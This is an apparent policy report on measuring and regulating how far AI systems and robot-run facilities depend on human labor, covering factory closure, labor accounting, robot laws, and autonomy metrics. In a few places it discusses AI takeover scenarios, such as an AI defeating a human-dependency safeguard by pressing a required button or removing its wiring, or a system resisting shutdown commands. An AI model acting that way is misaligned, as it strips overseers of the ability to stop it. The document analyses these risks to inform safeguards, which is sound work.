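Closure has three parts. Matter closure means the system can make all its own components, and energy closure means it can generate enough power in the right form. Information closure means it can control the whole process. A lunar factory controlled by operators on Earth would lack information closure even if it made all its own components.

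To check matter closure, the designers would imagine taking the factory apart and ask whether it could make each piece. If it couldn't make ball bearings, they would add a bearing machine, but that machine might contain parts that the factory couldn't make either. The list of parts would eventually stop growing if each part required fewer than one new part on average; otherwise, it would never end. Even then, the factory would have to make enough of each part, and fast enough. If it produced bearings at half the rate they wore out, it would still run down.

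Earlier studies of manufacturing in space estimated that 90–96% closure was possible for particular products. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The study measures this gap with the Tukey Ratio, the mass of outside supplies divided by the mass of everything the system needs to copy itself, so a fully closed system has a ratio of zero.

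The last few percent of a factory's materials require by far the most processing. Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that a lunar factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of output. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the 84 elements in their profile of American industry. On Earth, a company has even less reason to produce everything itself, because it can usually order a missing part.

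Computer chips are especially hard for a robot fleet to make, and AI systems run on them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites an estimate that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of chips, so they are usually listed first among vitamin parts. A Tukey Ratio would understate the dependence on chips because it is measured by weight. A data center that made everything except its chips might score well under 1% and still lose its computing power as the chips failed.

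A law about human labor would also need a stricter test than closure, because Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating even if people operate all its machines. They point to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which made nearly every part of its cars from raw materials from Ford's own mines, forests and rubber plantations. It also employed tens of thousands of workers. The United States as a whole makes machines that make more machines, but only with people's help. The NASA study did not determine how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

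### A formula for hidden labor

Economists already have a method for tracing the labor in a supply chain. Input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the twentieth century, starts from how much of each good an industry uses to make one unit of its own. Here is a made-up economy with a data center that employs nobody:

| To make one unit of | Power used | Parts used | Labor used directly |
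|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Power | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Parts | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |

The total labor is *L* = *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*. The matrix *A* holds the amounts of power and parts from the table, with one column for each product. The list *l* gives the direct labor each product needs, *f* is the final output wanted, here one unit of computing, and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The inverse (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ adds up every round of supply, including the parts for the power stations and the power to make those parts.

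With only two supplying industries, ordinary algebra gives the same answer. Total power is 0.3 for the data center plus 0.2 for each unit of parts. Total parts are 0.2 for the data center plus 0.1 for each unit of power:

power = 0.3 + 0.2 × parts
parts = 0.2 + 0.1 × power

The solution is about 0.347 units of power and 0.235 units of parts. The labor is then 2 × 0.347 + 5 × 0.235, or about 1.87 per unit of computing, although the data center itself has no workers. If the power stations also became fully automated, 1.17 would remain in the parts factories. The total reaches zero only when no industry in the chain uses labor.

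In real estimates, too, a small staff depends on many supplier workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* estimates about 337 supplier jobs for every 100 direct jobs in data processing and hosting, and 399 for every 100 in electric power. At the first ratio, the 357 permanent workers projected for Abilene would depend on about 1,200 supplier workers. The true number is probably much higher, because the ratio comes from older data and an AI site has equipment worth far more per worker than an ordinary data processing site.

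The institute started from official tables, which a regulator could also use, but they have serious gaps. They leave out the labor needed to replace worn-out buildings and equipment, so the institute had to estimate it separately. This replacement labor could be most of the hidden labor for a site that must keep buying chips. The current series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* covers only domestic employment, so it omits the workers who make imported chips. The bureau also took the tables down in February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data, and promised corrected ones with its next projections.

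A larger problem is that the formula measures the labor a system uses now, which may be far more than it needs. The total doesn't separate essential work from the rest, and neither do the hours that Western Australia's mines report.

A government could also measure the work that robots do. For each kind of robot, it would multiply the number of robots by the hours each runs in a year and by its pace relative to a person's. For example, 10,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year at half a person's pace would do 25 million person-hours of work, about as much as 12,500 full-time workers. The pace is largely guesswork, since the same robot may outperform a person at one task and fail at another. The government also couldn't tell from the total whether the robots still need people, because they could do 99% of the work in a supply chain that would stop without the other 1%.

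### Cotra's self-sufficient AI and Lee's objections

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting milestone in January 2026, partly because people could not agree on what "artificial general intelligence" meant. Under her definition, an AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after everyone on Earth suddenly died, starting with the chips, robots, mines and power stations it already had. It would eventually have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran out. She thinks such a population is more likely than not to exist within ten years, and might exist within five.

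This milestone depends on what people let AI systems do and on what the systems can do. If everyone died while humans still ran the power stations, the grid might fail even if AI systems were capable of running it. Cotra doubts that AI systems would be capable of such work for long before they were used for it. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work, and regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay them by no more than a couple of years. A law that reserved jobs for people would be an attempt to make that delay much longer.

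She considers weaker milestones more relevant to policy. One is an AI population kept going by millions of robots and only a thousand people, who need no special skills because the AI systems direct them. Lee agrees that something like this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

His main reason is that the jobs robots can't do are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. The same goes for people who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. This is a good argument that a thousand workers wouldn't be enough, but it doesn't obviously show that tens of millions are needed. If it takes five people to cover one job around the clock, ten million workers could cover two million jobs. The mines, chip plants and power stations that AI systems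 depend on probably don't have that many jobs that only a person could do, and one crew can look after many telephone poles.

Lee also seems to have in mind everything a modern civilization makes, but AI systems would not need farms, hospitals or clothes. Nobody knows how many industries they could do without, and the NASA study left the same question open about its machine economy.

Lee also raises the problem of tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Her first point seems strong, because the AI systems would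 be learning while the experts were still at work. Lee is less sure that automation would be profitable, since a chip plant might not run much faster without its staff.

The objection about repairs is harder to answer. Lee visited Starship, which makes sidewalk delivery robots, and wrote that the robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, they still aren't everywhere. He doesn't think they needed a major hardware breakthrough, and suspects that reliability, repair costs and thin profits held them back. He expects that producing hundreds of millions of cheap, durable humanoids will take another 10 to 20 years after someone builds one that matches a person. His median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

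Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about how much hardware limits robots. Cotra thinks software is the bigger obstacle. If so, better AI could make existing humanoids much more useful. Lee thinks robots' hands and durability are also far behind. He expects specialized machines to leave people a small but essential share of the work, but he would change his mind if cheap, easily repaired humanoids spread quickly. Cotra would rather track automation across the whole supply chain. She wants someone to map which of its jobs people still do and how many of those workers AI systems could lose without being affected.

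That map would be very useful to a regulator, but it might not settle the question in time. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do occasional tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. A law that took effect only once self-sufficiency was certain would not apply during that period.

### How quickly the need for people could fall

Forethought divides industrial growth after advanced AI into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots replace the workers and factories build more factories. In the third, microscopic machines build things much faster than large ones can.

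Industry could hire more people in the first stage, as office workers who lost their jobs to AI move into manual work. If a law measured industry's dependence on people by counting workers, that measure would then rise just before the dependence collapsed.

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought tentatively estimates that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could double it in about a year at first. One of its methods compares the value of American manufacturing's yearly output with the value of its buildings and machines, which gives a doubling time of about two years. It then adjusts for factories that run day and night under better management. In the last stage, doubling might take days or weeks, an estimate based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. These are rough numbers from a research note, and those for later stages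 are especially speculative.

Even a one-year doubling time would be a problem for a regulator that relied on input-output tables, because detailed tables often appear years after the data were collected. At that rate, a table based on five-year-old data would describe an economy with 1/32 as many robots as the current one.

### Site, company, country or world?

The made-up data center shows how much the answer depends on where the counting stops:

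| Boundary | Labor counted per unit of computing |
|---|---|
| The data center alone | 0 |
| A company that runs the data center and generates its power | 0.60 |
| A country that does both but imports its parts | 0.60 |
| The world | 1.87 |

A single site is the easiest to inspect, but testing it in isolation gives misleading results. A law that applies wherever nobody works on site would cover an unstaffed building that depends on thousands of people elsewhere. Limiting the law to sites that could make everything they need would leave it covering nothing, because no site today comes close.

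A company has a payroll and can pay a fine. But if the data center's owner sold its power station, the labor on its books would fall from 0.60 to zero without any physical change. A company could also become dependent on others on paper by buying from a fully automated supplier.

Countries have statistical agencies and customs records, so they could measure much more of the chain. A national figure is more useful for some dangers than for others. A country that had automated everything except its imported chips would still depend on foreign workers, which would be some protection against a rogue AI system. But that dependence would do little to protect the country's own citizens from a government that no longer needed them.

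Only a boundary around the whole world matches Cotra's definition, and that is the hardest boundary for a court to use. Each supplier might automate its own work and keep buying everything else, so the world's industry could become self-sufficient while every site and company still relied on others. The last essential human job might disappear at an ordinary bearing factory that had only done what its competitors did years before. A legislature could therefore measure labor across as much of the supply chain as it has data for, but it would have to place legal duties on particular companies and sites.

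## Should the law look at what a machine can do or at what it needs from people?

A legislature can define levels of physical autonomy by what a system can do or by what it still needs from people. A capability-based law might restrict every robot that can repair a pump, while a dependency-based law might restrict every factory that could keep working for three months after its mechanics left.

Governments often define machines by what they can do, and several American examples from 2025 and 2026 show where such definitions go wrong. There seems to be no existing definition based on what a machine needs from people, so the best way to find the problems with this approach is to draft a definition and test it on some cases.

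### The American import rule

On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" from the American market. The FCC must authorize the design of most electronic products before companies can import or sell them, which is a form of type approval. It blocked the robots by adding them to its Covered List of security risks, because it cannot authorize anything on that list. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), models it had already authorized can stay on sale, and the rule doesn't affect sales to the federal government.

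The definition, which Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) quotes in full, covers a mobile machine only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can move on the ground, navigate or avoid obstacles.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, by following commands, responding to sensor data, or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
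- It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- It can connect to a network, with or without wires, at 200 kilobits per second or more.
- It has software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote command.

The definition also excludes network-connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, uncrewed underwater vehicles, medical devices (including powered wheelchairs) and robots fixed in one place, such as the arms on a production line.

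A manufacturer can easily check much of this by weighing the robot and measuring its connection speed. Lawyers still disagree about borderline cases. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) says the rule covers the mobile robots used in warehouses, while K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) warns that a warehouse guided vehicle might not be covered, depending on its features. Both could be right, since some of these vehicles only follow a strip on the floor.

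The rule is meant to protect supply chains and prevent hacking. One incident behind it, according to K&L Gates, was a security flaw that in early 2026 gave outsiders access to thousands of household robots, including their live camera feeds and maps of people's homes. The FCC has confirmed that the rule covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers. That makes sense given its purpose, because someone could spy on a family through a vacuum's camera even though the vacuum can't do much else.

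The same definition would work badly in a law about self-sufficiency. It covers a tracked camera that does nothing unless a technician steers it, because following remote commands is enough to qualify. But it leaves out a robot that carries all its software on board and has no network connection, even though such a robot would be harder for anyone outside to switch off. It also leaves out fixed arms, although a robot factory would need many of them.

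American-made robots are exempt too. A robot counts as American if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The rule would therefore not affect an Ohio factory that built robots from Ohio parts with nobody in the building. Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* describes the rule as partly industrial policy, because it gives American robot makers a protected market. Foreign manufacturers that want an exemption must submit a plan for moving production to the United States. The rule may even bring highly automated American robot factories sooner.

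### Bills that define robots by their bodies

In November 2025 Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act to address security risks from foreign robots. Alden and Michael explain that its drafters wanted to exclude vacuums, self-driving cars and factory arms, so they defined a humanoid by its shape. A humanoid must simulate the human form, with a head, torso, arms and legs, or have a configuration that "resembles a human silhouette". Several companies now sell robots with two arms and a torso on a wheeled base, and a court would have to decide whether these look human enough to meet the definition.

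A 2026 bill called the GUARD Act has a more precise definition but leaves out more machines. It would require intelligence agencies to consider certain robots for the Covered List, defined as machines that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs". This excludes machines that move on wheels or six legs.

The defense bill that the House of Representatives passed on July 22, 2026, includes a measure of the same name, section 163. Cleary Trade Watch (2026), a law firm's blog, says the measure would stop the Defense Department from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries such as China. The measure exempts industrial robots permanently installed in controlled manufacturing environments.

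Alden and Michael think legislators resort to defining robots by shape because the standards give so little guidance on how to assess autonomy. But shape is a poor guide to autonomy and a worse one to self-sufficiency. A law restricting robots with legs would cover a humanoid that a worker controls with a headset, but not a wheeled robot that could rebuild its own arm.

### Warning signs in the superintelligence bill

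The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence and any AI system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, names two of the traits: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

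None of these five traits concerns physical independence, so an AI system could run its own power station and repair its own servers without having any of them. The closest is modifying its own functions, but that phrase more naturally describes rewriting software than replacing cooling pumps. The new federal agency in Sanders and Casar's summary would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. This is related to a system's dependence on people, because people who could not shut it down by command might still stop it by refusing to maintain it, but the summary does not make that connection.

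Physical independence might still matter indirectly. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". A developer could argue in court that a system which needs people to run its power grid can't do that. But Cotra thinks AI systems might take over while still relying on people, which suggests the argument could fail.

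The bill also shows how easily a capability test can cover existing products. Reason points out that the sponsors, when announcing the bill, said today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. Both are traits the bill would ban. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who misjudged what "could lead to" covers might face them. A ban on robots that "could lead to self-sufficiency" would have the same fault, and might cover the two-arm system that Microsoft's researchers built to plug in cables.

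### RAND's combinations of capabilities

A more selective framework, published by Vermeer and colleagues at RAND in September 2025, arranges ways of managing robot risks in a pyramid. Safe design is at the base, so that a broken robot moves out of the way and waits for someone to fetch it. Physical security and cybersecurity are above that. Law is at the top, and ranges from making manufacturers liable for harm to banning the most dangerous operations.

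The robots that worry them most combine high mobility, hands that can manipulate objects, and an onboard computer large enough to run AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. If millions of people owned such robots, one hack or software update might turn the robots into an army. A robot with only one of these features, such as a hacked vacuum that can move around the house but can't pick up a knife, is much less dangerous.

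They also think most restrictions should depend on where a robot works. They would usually allow a robot vacuum in homes and offices but keep it out of military command centers. Each robot should have only the features its job requires, and a company would have to justify adding more.

Even so, they conclude that nearly all, if not all, broad restrictions on combinations of capabilities would have an economic cost. A robot's hands, for example, make it both useful and dangerous. They add that inspections might not keep up with the number of robots.

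RAND's advice to favor specialized robots makes sense as a defense against hijackers, but it does much less to prevent self-sufficiency. Drexler's production line of 1,000 simple devices is extremely specialized, yet a set of such lines might supply most of what a robot fleet needs. A law about self-sufficiency could still borrow RAND's idea of restricting robots only in certain places. Instead of the places where an attack would do the most harm, it would cover those that AI systems most depend on to keep running, such as power stations, chip plants and data centers.

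### Two sample clauses

A capability clause for this purpose might read:

> A person needs a license to operate a machine that can (a) move around a site, (b) grip and manipulate many kinds of objects, and (c) work out for itself how to repair or replace parts of other machines.

The conditions on movement and gripping come from RAND's list. The condition on repairs replaces RAND's onboard computer condition, because a robot that planned its repairs on a distant server would be just as useful to a facility trying to operate without mechanics. To meet the repair condition, a robot would usually need what the Foundation for American Innovation calls a high-autonomy control system.

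A dependency clause might read:

> A person needs a license to operate a facility that could keep up at least half its normal output for 90 days with no one working there or directing it from elsewhere. This test assumes that power, fuel and materials keep arriving.

The thresholds of one half and 90 days are arbitrary, and changing them would change some of the results. The table applies both clauses to four cases. For comparison, it also applies the import rule, assuming the machines are new foreign models on sale in the United States.

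| Case | Import rule | Capability clause | Dependency clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot that brings shelves to human packers | Usually applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Driverless iron ore mine with remote controllers | Probably applies to the trucks, but not the trains | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Present-day AI data center | Applies only to any mobile robots | Doesn't apply | Applies if cooling and power hold out |
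| Factory of fixed robots that can build robots for 90 days unaided | Applies only to mobile carriers | Doesn't apply | Applies |

A warehouse robot that carries shelves can move around but can't grip or repair anything, so the capability clause doesn't restrict it. The dependency clause concerns the whole warehouse, which would ship no orders once the packers left.

Suppose the company replaces the packers with two-armed robots on wheels, and the manufacturer sells the same model to repair shops. The capability clause would apply to all the robots, even if they only packed boxes. The dependency clause would apply only if the warehouse could also unload its trucks and keep its conveyors running without people.

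The capability clause doesn't apply to a mine's driverless haul trucks, because they can't grip anything. The import rule probably does, because its exclusion for connected vehicles refers to those made mainly for public roads. The dependency clause doesn't apply to the Greater Nammuldi mine, because people operate the excavators there and loading would stop on the first day without them.

Automating the excavators might not be enough to bring the mine under the dependency clause. If each truck got stuck about once a month and nobody freed it, about half the fleet would be out of action within three weeks. The mine would probably come under the clause once robots could free and repair the trucks, and the capability clause might then cover those robots as well.

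Data centers are the hardest case for the dependency clause. At the failure rates in Meta's 32,000-GPU training job, between 85% and 95% of the servers would still work after 90 days without repairs. So if the cooling and power held out, an ordinary data center would need a license as a facility that can run without people, even though it employs hundreds of them and would eventually stop working without them.

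A longer period would not reliably fix this, since more than half of the servers might last a year. If the test required 90% of normal output instead of half, the result would depend on which failure rate the regulator believed, and engineers could honestly disagree about whether the site was legal. Capacity would fall below 90% after about 59 days at the higher rate and about 170 days at the lower one.

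The capability clause fails for a robot factory. In a factory like FANUC's, carriers move, arms grip, and machine tools cut metal. If fixed devices also did the repairs, the factory could run itself even though no single machine met all three conditions. Extending the clause to groups of machines would fix this, but a court would then have to decide which machines belonged to each group.

The dependency clause handles the factory much better because it ignores how the machines divide up the work. FANUC's reported 30-day run would not trigger the clause by itself, but a 90-day run would. This result depends on assuming that deliveries continue. Otherwise the factory would stop when it ran out of bearings, and it would remain legal however automated it became. The assumption also means that the clause applies to a factory that still relies on the people who make its bearings.

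The law also needs to define "facility" carefully. Sanders introduced the data center moratorium bill in the Senate on March 25, 2026. The draft on the Senate website defines an AI data center as the buildings, equipment and other "stationary items" on a site (U.S. Senate, 2026). That definition works for a ban on construction, but in a dependency clause it might leave out mobile repair robots, the machines most likely to replace the staff.

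### Harmless machines and outdated rules

Rules based on what a machine can do tend to cover harmless machines, because they apply to everything the machine could do and most owners will use only a little of that. A humanoid that can replace a pump in a power station can probably replace one in a dishwasher. RAND's approach would help, since a licensing rule could apply at the power station and not in the kitchen. But robots are easy to move, so a regulator would need to know where they all were.

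A dependency clause also covers some harmless facilities. A solar farm could easily produce half its normal output for 90 days with nobody there, because so little can go wrong rather than because it can maintain itself. A legislature could exempt such facilities by name, but the list might grow long.

Capability rules also become outdated quickly. Alden and Michael expect that bills based on today's robot bodies will soon be obsolete. The import rule's weight limit would already exclude the tiny machines that Cotra thinks might one day make AI systems self-sufficient, unless a court counted the combined weight of a swarm. This objection is weaker if an agency can update the rule. Sidley counts four broad categories of foreign products, including drones and routers, added to the Covered List in eight months. An agency that moves this fast can keep up with new robot designs, although companies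 get less warning about what will be illegal next year.

A dependency rule should go out of date more slowly than a capability rule, but it may take effect too late. A capability rule can stop a robot before anyone sells it, while a dependency rule might apply only after an owner had built the factory and customers had come to rely on it, when closing it would be expensive and unpopular. Vermeer and colleagues argue for acting while robots are still few and their designs are cheap to change, and they doubt that waiting until the technology arrives would leave enough time.

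A facility could also stop depending on people very quickly. If capable robots were already common, an owner could pass an inspection in March with 200 human mechanics, buy 200 robots in April and need nobody by May. Judging each facility by whether it needed people on inspection day would miss this.

### When needing people gives them no control

A dependency rule has the weakness Cotra identified in the safety argument, because whoever controls a facility might pay or coerce the few people it needs. A robot factory that could not run without 20 people to fit its bearings would comply for years, even if those people had almost no say in what it did.

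A legislature could make this harder by requiring a facility to need more people, who work for several independent companies and who have a legal right to refuse work. But every extra job adds to the cost, and a right to refuse isn't much use to someone threatened by the government that is supposed to enforce it.

Keeping people in these jobs could also help with recovery after an attack. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if hijacked robots carried out a large attack, there might not be enough trained people to restore power and other services, because robots would have taken over the work. If a dependency rule kept thousands of people working as mechanics, they could do those repairs even if they had never had much control over their employers.

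Owners could also deliberately make a facility dependent on people. They might wire a factory to shut down unless somebody presses a button every morning. The factory would then fall outside the sample clause, because it would need that person to keep running, whereas a token guard's absence changes nothing. But an AI system with one capable robot could press the button itself or remove the wiring in an afternoon.

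To deal with the button, the clause would have to ignore any human task that the available machines could do instead. An inspector would then have to assess those machines' capabilities. The two kinds of definition are therefore less separate than they look, because a facility needs a mechanic only if no available machine can do the mechanic's job.

### Combining the two tests

If a legislature required a license when either sample clause applied, the law would cover the robot factory, but also the kitchen humanoid, the solar farm and probably every large data center. Requiring a license only when both clauses applied would exempt all of them, including the robot factory, which is the case that matters most.

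It would be better to apply the capability test to the whole facility:

> A person needs a license to operate a facility if (a) the machines available to it can together do nearly all the repairs it needs, and (b) the facility could keep up at least half its normal output for 90 days without people.

This version gives more sensible results. The solar farm doesn't need a license, because it has no machines that repair it. A present-day data center doesn't need one either, because the robots now on trial can't do most of its repairs. The robot factory does need one if its machines can maintain one another, whatever their shape. Because pressing a button isn't a repair, an owner could still try to use that task to avoid the license under the 90-day test. The clause should therefore say that a person's work counts only if the available machines can't do it.

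People would argue over the terms "available" and "nearly all." "Available" has to include robots the owner could quickly bring in from elsewhere, or the 200 robots that arrive in April wouldn't count in March. But if it included every robot on the market, a facility's legal status would change whenever a manufacturer released a better model. "Nearly all" prevents an owner from avoiding the restrictions by leaving one trivial repair to a person. But the few repairs left to people may be ones the facility can't do without, in which case the clause would restrict a site that still depended heavily on people.

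The combined clause would still take effect late, since it applies only once a facility is close to independence. A legislature could add a lighter duty that starts earlier, such as requiring companies that sell repair-capable robots to report where the robots go. The import rule's exemption process already collects some of the relevant information. A manufacturer has to list its components and where they come from, identify any sole suppliers, explain how it would cope with losing one, and say how many people it employs in the United States. Officials use the answers to judge security risks, but they could ask similar questions to learn which human jobs a robot maker still depends on. Reporting would also cost much less than a ban, which matters if RAND is right about how much restrictions cost.

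None of this would help the 20 people fitting bearings. As long as no machine could take over their work, the combined clause would not cover their factory, no matter who gave them orders.

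## Can autonomy be measured by interventions or by hours without staff?

The combined clause in the previous section depends on whether a facility could run for 90 days without people. A regulator could judge this from records of interventions or of unattended runtime. Interventions are the human actions, on site or remote, that a system needs to continue, and unattended runtime is how long a machine or facility runs without any. California tried a version of the intervention count for self-driving cars and dropped it in 2026, while European countries use a version of unattended runtime for steam boilers.

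### What each measure leaves out

An intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by an amount of use, such as hours, miles or finished tasks. Suppose a warehouse robot needs someone to press its restart button ten times a day, and a data center needs a turbine specialist to visit once a year. The robot has 3,650 interventions a year and the data center has one, although anyone in the warehouse can press the button. A rate therefore means little unless the record also shows how long each intervention took and who could do it.

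The rate also depends on the surroundings. A robot that gets stuck once a week on a clean floor may get stuck every hour on a cluttered one, so a fair comparison has to hold the operational design domain constant.

The hardest part of counting interventions is deciding which ones the machine needed. If a worker straightens a box that the robot would have picked up on its second try, the robot didn't need the help, but a log of the worker's actions wouldn't show that.

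Measuring unattended runtime takes less judgment, because an inspector mainly has to find out when somebody last did something. But it doesn't account for how hard the work is, so the solar-powered weather buoy from the first section would score higher than almost any factory. It also doesn't distinguish a run that ended because a motor broke from one that ended because a parts bin was empty.

A facility's autonomy is also not the same as the time it stands empty. Someone in another city can clear a plant's faults while the building is empty all weekend, and a plant can run for a week without needing any of the 50 people inside.

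### California's disengagement reports

In 2012, California's legislature allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required them to report disengagements, the occasions when a car's autonomous mode switched off because of a failure or a safety concern.

Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement counted if the technology detected a failure or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Each year, a company had to report the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode, describe the circumstances of its disengagements, and state whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started them.

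The reports covered only testing on California's public roads. Companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows regular commercial service. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, while all companies' testing in the year to November 2025 came to about 9 million. The reports therefore probably left out most of Waymo's driving, so the state had less information about the most widely used cars than about those being tested.

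Companies' figures weren't comparable, partly because the definition left so much to judgment. If a test driver brakes because a pedestrian seems about to step off the curb, the car might have braked too, so one company could decide that safety required the takeover and another that it didn't. In a blog post quoted by The Robot Report, Cruise, then one of Waymo's main rivals, gave its 2020 rate as one "reportable" disengagement per 28,520 miles. The word "reportable" suggests that Cruise also had disengagements it didn't count. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had already argued that teams were reporting different things.

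Companies also chose where to test, and quiet suburban streets produce fewer takeovers than a busy downtown. Waymo objected that the metric gave no relevant insight into what its system could do, and Claims Journal (2020) reports that Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called the reports "woefully inadequate" for most purposes other than the California DMV's own. The DMV partly agreed, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

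Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, compared Nuro's disengagement rates for 2024 and 2025. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024, or one every 2,044 miles, and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles. The group took the increase as a bad sign for the robotaxi service Nuro was preparing with Uber and Lucid. It may have been, but the rate would also have risen if Nuro had moved to harder streets or told its test drivers to be more careful.

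### Thirty a day or 21 a year

The reports also conflicted with at least one safety operator's account. In Insurance Journal's *It Turns Out That Humans Are Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups* (2021), a former Waymo operator who had taken part in testing in San Francisco that year told Reuters that he had to disengage the system and intervene roughly 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over about 629,000 miles.

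If his car covered 150 miles a day, he was intervening every 5 miles. Waymo's report implies one disengagement every 30,000 miles.

Nobody has publicly explained the gap. In a February letter to Waymo, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the reason "unclear". (The letter describes the man as a remote operator, but Reuters describes him as a safety operator.) The two figures cover different years, and San Francisco may have been harder to drive in than the places where Waymo tested in 2020. Waymo may also have reported only the takeovers it judged necessary for safety. But that would not easily explain all of the man's examples, because one was a car failing to stop fast enough for a red light.

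If a law set a threshold of, say, one intervention per 1,000 miles, the same car could fall above or below it depending on whose count the court accepted.

### What California counts now

The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and they abolished the disengagement reports. Car companies had opposed expanding the reports, arguing that test drivers often switch the system off for routine or precautionary reasons. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the department accepts this argument and says it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. After a 120-day transition, companies have to report four other things:

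- **Immobilizations.** A car with no driver stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it, either at the scene or remotely.
- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
- **Hard braking.** During testing, a car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
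- **Miles traveled.** This gives the other figures a denominator.

Immobilizations are much more useful than hard braking for judging whether a car needs people, because an immobilized car goes nowhere until a person acts. Hard braking is mainly evidence about safety. The company must also report how many minutes the car was stopped, what the company tried before somebody drove the car, and whether several of its cars stopped at once. A factory could keep the same kind of record whenever a production line stopped and did not restart until a person acted.

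The definition still misses a good deal of human work. If a stuck car gets around a parked van on a remote worker's advice, that doesn't count as an immobilization. A breakdown in the depot doesn't count either, because the car isn't in a traffic lane. Charging, cleaning and repairs are also left out.

The new definition could leave out many stops like those during a power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. But the California State Assembly also says the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. Under the definition, a stop that ended without anyone driving or retrieving the car would not count as an immobilization, even if the car had waited for a remote worker's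 advice.

Counting only system failures causes a similar problem, because it misses cases where a working car still needs a person. If a test driver takes over every afternoon where the mapped area ends, nothing has failed, but the car can't go any farther without a person. The DMV has good reason to ignore takeovers that involve no malfunction, since it wants to find dangerous cars.

### How long a boiler may run alone

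A steam boiler can explode if its pressure gets too high or its water too low, so an attendant traditionally stayed with it. An Austrian statute in the legal database JUSLINE generally requires constant attendance, but lets the attendant leave an automated boiler as far as safety allows. Other European countries have similar exceptions, usually limited to 24 or 72 hours without an attendant.

European Union law sets the basic design requirements, which CLAP's *Guideline H-15* (2016) interprets for boilers without continuous supervision. The heating must be able to run only while all the safety systems are working. Limiters must cut off the heat if the pressure, temperature or water level leaves its permitted range. After a fault, the boiler must get rid of its leftover heat without human help and must not restart by itself. The guideline allows 24 hours without continuous supervision if an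 attendant tests the limiters at suitable intervals. Countries can ask for additional measures, such as automatic monitoring of the water, before they allow a longer period.

The 2024 European standard for shell boilers, a common industrial type, recommends how to operate and test them for both 24-hour and 72-hour periods. According to iTeh Standards' *Shell Boilers*, the recommendations are in an advisory annex, and each boiler system can have its own maximum. These limits are therefore common practice, not a single European rule.

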